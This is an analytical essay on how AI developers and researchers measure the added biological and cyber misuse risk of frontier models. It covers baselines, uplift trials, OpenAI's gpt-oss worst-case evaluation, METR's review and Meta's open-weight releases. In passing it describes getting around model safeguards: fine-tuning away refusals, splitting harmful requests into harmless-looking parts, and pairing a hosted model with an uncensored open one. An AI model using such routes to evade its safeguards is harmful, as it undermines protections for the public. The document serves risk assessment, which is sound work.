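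Microsoft uses a post-AI baseline that moves as new tools and models become available. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has assessors look at the uplift that a model provides "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". Rivals' hosted models could also count as "available tools", although Microsoft does not name them. This comparison is part of a broader assessment that also covers safeguards and social factors. The results of that assessment "then inform" the model's risk rating in the 2025 version and "may also inform" it in the 2026 version. On the wording alone, assessors can compare the new model with the best open-weight model and find a difference of 0.3 points, but they don't have to give that result any particular weight.

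Amazon's wording is the hardest to interpret. The weapons and cyberattack thresholds in its February 2025 framework both depend on whether a model gives material uplift beyond public research and "existing tools, such as internet search". The search example suggests the 2.3-point figure. But an open-weight model is also an existing tool, and an assessor who includes it gets 0.3. Williams and colleagues noted that "existing tools" might include other models. Amazon could settle this by adding "excluding other AI models" or "including other AI models".

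### A forecast and a fixed reference point

People often use the word "baseline" for two different things. One is a forecast of what will happen if the developer withholds the model, which helps the developer decide whether to release it. The other is a fixed reference point, such as the state of the world in 2023, which helps everyone see whether the danger is growing.

In the example, with 1,000 attempts a year, a forecast might be that 33 succeed if the developer releases the model. If it doesn't, and every attacker switches to the best open-weight model, 30 succeed, so the release adds 3 a year. But some attackers may not know about the open-weight model or may be unable to run it. If 600 of the attempts use it and 400 use only search engines, 22 succeed (18 and 4), and the release adds 11. If instead every attacker can use the open-weight model and a rival publishes a model as capable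 as the new one after three months, withholding the new model makes a difference only during those months, and the release adds less than one success in the first year. The three forecasts use the same measurements and differ only in what they assume about attackers and rivals.

Comparing risk with a fixed reference point is simpler than forecasting what would happen if the developer withheld its model. If 10 attempts in 1,000 succeeded in 2023 and 33 succeed now, the increase is 23, whatever other developers would have released. The developer cannot infer from this increase what withholding its model would achieve, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible for all 23. But a forecast would not show that the danger has more than tripled, because a developer could correctly predict that its release adds less than one success a year while successes rise from 10 to 33.

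A comparison with the past also includes changes unrelated to AI, as the Forum points out. Suppose that cheaper laboratory equipment has raised the success rate of people without AI from 1.0% in 2023 to 1.6% today. Compared with 2023, the increase is still 23 successes, but only 17 of them are due to AI. To isolate AI's effect, an assessor has to estimate what the success rate would be today without modern AI, which is more like a forecast than a historical record. Either that estimate or the 2023 figure could be called a pre-AI baseline. Anthropic's footnote fixes the AI models at 2023 but not the laboratory equipment, and Meta's "net new" test refers to the tools that exist now, minus general-purpose AI, so neither company is simply comparing today with 2023.

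Developers can measure risk against a static baseline without using it to decide whether to release a model. The Forum's main objection to a static baseline is that it could handicap a developer whose rivals are less careful, but this applies only to using it as a release rule. A developer can publish both figures, "our model adds 3 successes a year" and "the yearly total is now 23 above its 2023 level". This requires extra testing, since the assessors need a control group without modern AI as well as one with it.

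*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if forecasts include models that rivals have not yet released, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. In the example, the forecast of less than one added success depends entirely on the rival publishing its model in three months. If the rival makes the same calculation about the developer, both release. Each can then cite the other's release as proof that its forecast was right, but nobody can check what either would have done if the other had held back.

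The difference between a forecast and a reference point also came up when Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that speed up AI research, and the company had to decide what to compare the speed with. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI capabilities used to improve by 10 units a year and still do, but would now improve by only 5 without AI tools because the easier discoveries are used up. AI has then doubled the pace of research compared with what it would be now without the tools, but the pace is the same as in the past. Anthropic chose the comparison with the past, so this case would not cross the threshold. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the slowdown from other causes could go on cancelling the help from AI.

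## Measuring what a model adds to search engines and textbooks

An assessor who chooses search engines and textbooks as the baseline still has to measure how well people do with those tools and how much better they do with the model. The most direct method is an uplift trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model. Everyone attempts the same task, which stands in for part of a real attack. Judges score the work without knowing who had the model, and the researchers compare the two groups' scores.

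If participants picked their own group, more capable people might choose the model, and researchers could not separate the model's effect from the participants' skill. Random assignment spreads capable people across both groups, though chance can still put more of them in one. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

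### Two studies from January 2024

The RAND and OpenAI studies that found no significant difference with 2023 models appeared in January 2024 and are now mainly useful as examples of the method.

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 12 teams of three researchers to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, a different one for each team. The teams had seven weeks and at most 80 hours per member. Eight experts in biology or security then rated the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

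Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 points, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least that large would occur about two times in three if the model made no difference. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to act on.

With so few teams, the study could have missed a substantial benefit from the models. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. The data show only that the researchers detected no difference with these two models. This is a weaker claim than RAND's conclusion, quoted in Walsh's (2024) article on the limits of such studies, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by groups outside government. One of the models also refused many detailed questions and sent its users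 back to the internet, so its scores are a poor guide to what an attacker could get from a model without safeguards.

Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two of them, with little knowledge of biology or language models, came last and third from last among all 15 teams. The third, skilled at getting around refusals, came first, but mostly because its members read published research carefully. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

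OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, each about a different stage of making a biological weapon and a different organism, so that nobody could assemble a complete method. Graders marked the answers out of ten.

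GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the increase was not large enough to be conclusive. The researchers had run separate tests for each task, measure and group of participants. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they set a stricter threshold for each one. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

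OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance is the right standard. Scientists designed the usual methods to avoid false alarms. In a test for danger, a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, which may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which participants attempted a complex but common procedure with or without ChatGPT o1. The pilot was too small to produce significant results.

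*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in a biological science. They attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The control group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off.

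The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before anyone graded them. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began, so they could not pick a more favorable one afterwards.

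Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, this difference was significant.

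The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the other group had got that far. They then fitted a statistical model to the results from all five tasks. They estimated that language models would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that language models helped at all. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be, but it uses much more of the data than a comparison based only on the nine people who completed the core tasks.

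Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

### How little a null result rules out

Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting a much higher success rate than they found. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

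Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, their trial had about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a real doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, equivalent to a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%. An assessor who gave an effect that large a 20% chance beforehand should still give it about a 14% chance after a null result.

To see how large a trial would need to be, suppose that 5% of people succeed without a model and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

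n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in a test that looks for differences in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Their sum squared is 7.84, so each group needs 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people. The total of 860 is more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. If each person attended all 39 sessions, they would together spend about 134,000 hours in the laboratory.

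Researchers can use fewer participants by choosing an easier task. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 25% to 50% takes only about 55 people per group. But an easier task is usually a smaller part of an attack, so researchers learn more precisely how much the model helps with something less important. Counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, involves a similar compromise, because an attacker can complete more steps of a procedure and still fail.

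The range of effects that a trial leaves possible is usually more informative than whether the result was significant. On the main outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The interval for the later estimate has the same upper end, by coincidence, but a much higher lower end. These results offer some reassurance to a developer whose safeguards depend on whether a model triples novices' success, but not to one worried about a doubling. OpenAI found it difficult to decide how large an increase would be dangerous, and Hong and colleagues note there is still no agreement on what counts as meaningful uplift.

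Developers' own trials have tended to be even smaller. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested novices over extended periods before it released Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in 2025. Novices with the models did notably better on a task about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The paper also describes earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with eight to ten participants. Small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference, whether real or due to chance, stands out among so few people. Anthropic could still reasonably act on such a result if it thought a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm.

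Outsiders often cannot check these trials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of uplift. One complained that the documents developers publish with their models often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, although the researchers had approached others.

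### Answering questions and doing the work

Language models help novices much more with biology on a computer than in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions and computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with models beat them on three.

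This result is compatible with the one from the Cambridge laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Many of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' trial were multiple choice, and the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Part of the novices' gain came simply from having access to something that could answer the question. In the laboratory, participants had to turn the answer into a working experiment.

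The result of a trial also depends on who takes part. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained more than students, but the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions and the students had the standard one, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, while novices often can't. Similarly, the review says that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

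A trial with undergraduates could show little uplift from a model that greatly helps a trained biologist. It would be especially uninformative about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns a well-resourced team. Recruiting such a team for a two-month trial would cost far more than recruiting students, and its members still wouldn't have an attacker's motives.

Researchers also have to choose one route to a harmful outcome to study. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory, so their trial did not include obtaining materials and setting up. If a model were most useful for those steps, the trial could not detect that help. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on others.

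### Out of date by publication

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the eight-week trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so few had much time to use either. RAND's results were also about six months old when published.

The delay matters because some of the barriers participants met were faults in the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back through participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on DNA assembly, which required participants to choose the right pieces on a computer before joining them at the bench. By the original count, 56 people in the model group requested the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, which seemed to show that hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

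But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure probably overstates novices' practical skill, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, poor advice from the models seems to explain some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think future trials could find more uplift, though only a new trial could confirm this.

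Repeating a trial is slow and expensive because researchers have to recruit new participants every time. Developers may also change a hosted model during a trial without telling anyone. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that what was nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests. If the change affects everyone in the model group equally, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service, so researchers cannot learn much from it about any one version.

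People also get better at using models. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from a model but could succeed with it after six months of learning to use such tools. Participants in the Cambridge trial had four hours of training, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells, which suggests that practice alone may not be enough. Improvement over time is a particular problem for a developer about to publish weights, because a trial before release measures what people can do with the model now, but they will be able to download it for years.

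### AI answers in the comparison group

In an uplift trial, the control group can open a chatbot in another browser tab, whereas a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug. They may also get AI help without trying, because search engines now display AI-written answers above their results. Researchers call this contamination. It improves the control group's results and narrows the gap between the groups, so a trial may find no benefit from a useful model.

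In the example of a model that doubles success from 5% to 10%, the control group's success rate would rise to 6% if a fifth of its members used the same model and benefited just as much. The trial would then need about 720 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A researcher who had recruited 430 per group and found no effect would probably not know why.

OpenAI told control participants that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines, and a supervisor watched the biologists' screens. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. They also logged every use of the models on their own platform, but could not rule out that someone had used a model elsewhere. Some participants found test questions posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting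 data on one of the tests early.

Hong and colleagues took the most thorough precautions. Participants worked on laptops the researchers supplied, with AI tools blocked on the device and on the network. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging apps. The two groups worked in separate rooms. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. People have a reason to under-report cheating, so some of the trial organisers Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended an "amnesty" after the trial, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

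These precautions also determine which baseline the trial uses. A control group without any AI corresponds to a pre-AI baseline. To measure against a post-AI baseline, researchers would give the control group the models already available, and using them would not count as contamination. The result is hardest to interpret when only some control participants use AI, because the group then matches neither baseline.

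### Cheaper substitutes

Because trials are expensive, developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers or fixed marking criteria. A developer can run the same benchmark on its new model, its previous one and any open-weight model within days. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss consisted mostly of benchmarks.

Some benchmarks include scores from human experts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in practical laboratory work, outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Such scores provide a human baseline, but they don't measure how much better people perform with the model than without it. To conclude that the model adds risk, an assessor has to assume that attackers lack a comparable expert to ask, would know what to ask the model, could recognise a wrong answer, and are held back by a shortage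 of advice. If a shortage of advice stopped only one in ten would-be attackers and the other nine lacked the practical skill, even a perfect adviser would help only one in ten.

The trials suggest that the assumption about users is often wrong. Models working alone frequently outperformed the novices using them, and high benchmark scores did not lead to more completed experiments in the Cambridge laboratory. A benchmark could also understate the danger, since it typically records a single reply, while a patient user can ask follow-up questions and check one model's answers against another's.

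Brent and McKelvey (2025) are much more worried in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published a year after the red-team study. They use examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and they want benchmarks that cover each key element of success. Such benchmarks would address one weakness of current tests, which may leave out the step where attackers get stuck. But without a comparison group, the examples cannot establish how much risk models add.

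Newer tests are closer to real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents, systems that work through several steps with little supervision, interpret raw experimental data. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) used records from real drug discovery and genomics projects. They gave agents everything the scientists knew at a particular moment, asked what experiment to do next, and marked the answers against what the laboratory decided. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

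A model that cannot do a task alone may still help someone else do it, so a low score is not necessarily better evidence than a high one. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. A trained biologist might know what hint to give, even if a novice did not, and could get considerably more from the model than its score suggests.

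## When a comparable model is already public

Developers often defend an open-weight release by arguing that people can already download a model that is about as dangerous. An assessor can check this by running the same tests on both models. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and it described its method in enough detail for outsiders to question parts of it.

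### OpenAI's two questions

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes and focused its safety tests on the larger one, which has about 117 billion parameters. Its safety framework sets "High" thresholds for biology, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the biology threshold if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. OpenAI found that gpt-oss, in the form it planned to release, was below all three thresholds.

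Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, however, so OpenAI also investigated whether they could bring the model up to High capability in biology or cybersecurity by training it further (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). It also examined whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other companies' models even though it had concluded that gpt-oss could not reach the High threshold. The comparison was an extra check, so OpenAI never had to argue that a model above the threshold is acceptable because similar models exist. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that OpenAI's researchers gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little to intervene once the weights are out.

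To find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become, the researchers acted as an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could not have built such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, while preserving its general ability. They then trained one copy further in biology, including the use of a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI kept both copies private. The researchers did not try this for self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and they thought more training was unlikely to change that.

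### What the tests showed

For biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. They also compared it with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from the hosted service by tricking the model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

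The table gives the results for the copy of gpt-oss with extra biology training. A protocol is a written procedure for a laboratory experiment.

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss against the experts | gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
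| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Clearly better than all three |

The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on the multiple-choice test and below it on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

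OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. It gave no figure for what would count as a significant advance.

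That conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the assessment, and OpenAI found that they had closed most of the gap. If it had finished the assessment before then, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance. SecureBio had already finished its tests by then, so its comparison does not include Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking.

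Only gpt-oss received the hostile training. This exaggerates its lead over competing models, which makes OpenAI's conclusion more credible. A competing model that almost matches the retrained gpt-oss without such training would probably do at least as well if it were retrained too.

The results on unpublished protocols are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion. Scientists wrote these questions from procedures they had used themselves and changed the details so that nobody could look up the answers. The questions test the kind of practical problem-solving that novices in the Cambridge laboratory struggled with. Both the retrained gpt-oss and the original did significantly better on them than the other open-weight models. Neither reached the experts' 36.4%, but a model that scores below experts can still be more useful to a novice than anything else they can download.

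For cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3. The retrained copy scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking competitions, and no model completed an attack on a simulated company network without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not. OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss adds little cybersecurity risk therefore depends on the model being a poor hacker, not on comparable models being available, so a developer could not use the same argument for a model that hacks well.

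Retraining removed the refusals, but OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the data it used to build gpt-oss and cut some biological data by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and the two scored about the same on biology. The filtering seems to have made little difference, so most of the reassurance has to come from the model's limits and the existence of similar models.

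### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its retraining method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

OpenAI asked METR for suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR said the approval process did not change its conclusions, but METR did remove a passage comparing the published paper with the earlier draft because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

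The review improved the tests. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Following its advice, OpenAI rechecked the test on published protocols, replaced a version that had overstated the models' performance, and trained gpt-oss further to find errors in protocols. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. It counted eight of the 17 as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine.

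The remaining disagreement is over how OpenAI decides a model has reached High. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. This mattered because o3, which METR described as close to the High threshold, had already beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on published protocols. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

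METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and leave them unchanged between releases. As a compromise, it suggested that they could show any update to the public or to outside reviewers before using it. Outsiders with the hardware can already check OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models, since they can download gpt-oss and Kimi K2 and test them side by side. But until OpenAI does something like what METR proposed, they cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the High threshold, because OpenAI has not published it.

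METR also pointed out that OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider anyone with more resources than its imagined attacker. A biology start-up, for example, could spend far more than that attacker on retraining gpt-oss for its own research and then publish the result. Attackers could download the improved model for free, so OpenAI's estimate of what they could do with their own budget would be too low, even if the start-up had no bad intentions.

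### Open-weight releases in 2026

Meta has published at least two open-weight models since August 2026, and it cited its own safety framework to justify both. The smaller, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model against its framework's standards for open-weight releases.

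Meta compared Muse Glimmer with two open models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer, a lightweight AI model* describes tests of coding, tool use and completing tasks over several exchanges, which help customers choose a model. An assessor of marginal risk could compare the same three models, but would have to remove their refusals and test them on dangerous tasks.

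Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a few companies or institutions should not control the most advanced AI, and that a balance of power favouring ordinary people is the foundation for dealing with safety risks. If he is right, releasing weights reduces the danger of concentrated power while possibly increasing other dangers. But his argument is for open models in general, so we cannot tell from it how much Muse Glimmer adds to what people could already download.

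In October Meta published a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes extra safety training for the open release and an evaluation of the most severe risks. It concludes that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release, but does not compare the model's risks with those of other open-weight models. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report.

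Meta disclosed more about its hosted model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* summarizes where the model stands relative to the company's thresholds and to other models of similar ability. Such a comparison would be more valuable for the open version, since Meta can still restrict the hosted one if it proves more dangerous than expected.

If Muse Spark Open is below every threshold for dangerous capabilities, and those thresholds are sound, the model is acceptable whether or not a substitute exists. Meta would find it hard to argue that attackers already have a substitute, because it advertises the model as the most capable of its kind from the US. If the model's dangerous abilities are as far ahead as its general ones, no other American open-weight model can fully replace it for an attacker, and Meta would have to point to a foreign one.

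Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI unit, gave security and performance as reasons for generally keeping the company's best models closed. This suggests Meta sees some risk in publishing a model that has no public equivalent, although performance is a commercial reason and Wang did not say which reason mattered more.

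### When a substitute cancels the added risk

Even if a proper comparison by the developer shows that an existing open-weight model helps attackers exactly as much as the new one, the release may still add risk, depending on how attackers behave. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same, though they do not claim the list is complete. They wrote it for companies that want to weaken their safeguards to match a competitor's, but the same conditions apply to publishing weights.

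A comparable public model reduces the marginal risk of a new release only if attackers know about that model. Williams and colleagues call this condition questionable, since developers may not have published what the existing model can do and attackers may pick the most famous one. A release by Meta or OpenAI gets press coverage around the world and appears on the main cloud platforms within hours. A state-backed group would probably have found a lesser-known equivalent anyway, but someone working alone might not have. Publishing a comparison can also alert attackers to the existing model, as OpenAI did when it reported that Kimi K2 did about as well as its own model on questions about biological weapons. This makes the existing model a better substitute because more attackers know about it, which also makes it more dangerous.

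Attackers must also be able to switch to the existing model easily. Williams and colleagues think switching is easy in most cases but again call the condition questionable, because some models need more computing power or are harder to set up. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one to run on computers with as little as 16. For someone with one such processor, an equally capable model that needs several is a poor substitute. OpenAI's test scores did not reflect such differences in hardware needs.

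Developers compete on this kind of convenience. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple computers. Before that release, people would have needed larger machines or a rented server to run a comparable model. The cost of renting would not stop a serious attacker, but the hosting company might keep records, and an attacker may be willing to buy two desktop computers to avoid that.

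The third condition is that two models together are no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two independent parts and both must succeed. One model gives the attacker a 60% chance of completing the first part and a 10% chance of completing the second, while the other gives 10% and 60%. With either model alone, the attacker succeeds 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1). An attacker who uses each model for the part it does better succeeds 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The two models would score the same on a test of the whole attack, so an assessor might conclude that releasing the second one adds no risk.

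OpenAI reported that no open model was consistently better than the others in biology, and argued from this that gpt-oss did not advance the field much. But the same result could also mean that each model is good at something different. The evidence for such complementary strengths is also weak, because several of the gaps between models were too small to distinguish from chance. The main exception is the test on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead.

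One of the outside reviewers' urgent recommendations, which would have addressed part of the problem, was to measure what an attacker could achieve by combining a hosted model with an open one that answers the questions the hosted model refuses. OpenAI declined because hosted models almost never refuse the harmless questions that make up most of its tests, so it would have learned little from the combined score. That is a good reason not to run the experiment with those questions, but it means that nobody tested the combination a sensible attacker would try first.

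The three conditions can go into one formula. Suppose attackers make N attempts a year and all use the new model once it is out. Let s be the share of them who would otherwise have used the existing model. Let u be how much either model raises the chance of success over other tools, and c the further increase from having both. Then:

added successes = N × [(1 − s) × u + s × c]

The first part covers people who would not have used the existing model, and the second covers people who can now use both. If everyone would have used the existing model (s = 1) and the two together are no better than one (c = 0), the release adds nothing. Suppose instead that N is 1,000, u is two percentage points, c is half a point, and 90% of attackers would have used the existing model. The release then adds 6.5 successes a year, about a third of the 20 it would add if no substitute existed. Of those 6.5, 4.5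 come from using the two models together and 2 come from attackers who didn't know about the existing model or couldn't run it.

So an assessor who only compares scores is assuming that s is 1 and c is 0. Estimating s would require studying what attackers currently use, which is difficult, but measuring c only requires adding a group with access to both models to an uplift trial. The assumption that s is close to 1 is most reasonable for well-informed attackers with money. It is much less reasonable for amateurs, who are the focus of OpenAI's High threshold in biology.

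### Accidents and loss of control

Substitution makes sense for misuse because an attacker goes looking for help and can turn to the public model instead. But a model can also harm ordinary users by behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Williams and colleagues give examples including bad health advice, help with suicide, and "AI psychosis", in which conversations with a model damage someone's mental health. The amount of this harm depends mainly on how many people use such models, and a new release can bring in people who were not using one before.

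Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people use an existing chatbot and that one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people, comes to serious harm each year because of its health advice. A second, equally risky chatbot attracts 5 million users. Two million of them leave the first chatbot, and three million had never used one. Now 13 million people use a chatbot, and 130 come to harm each year. The two million who switched face the same risk as before, so the 30 extra cases all come from the three million new users. The second chatbot adds fewer than 30 cases if some of those new users would otherwise have followed equally bad advice from a website or a friend.

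The same reasoning can count in favour of a release. If the new chatbot gave harmful advice half as often, harm among the two million who switched would fall from 20 cases a year to 10, although the three million new users would still add 15. The effect of a release depends on the new model's quality and where its users come from, and the existence of a similar model doesn't determine either.

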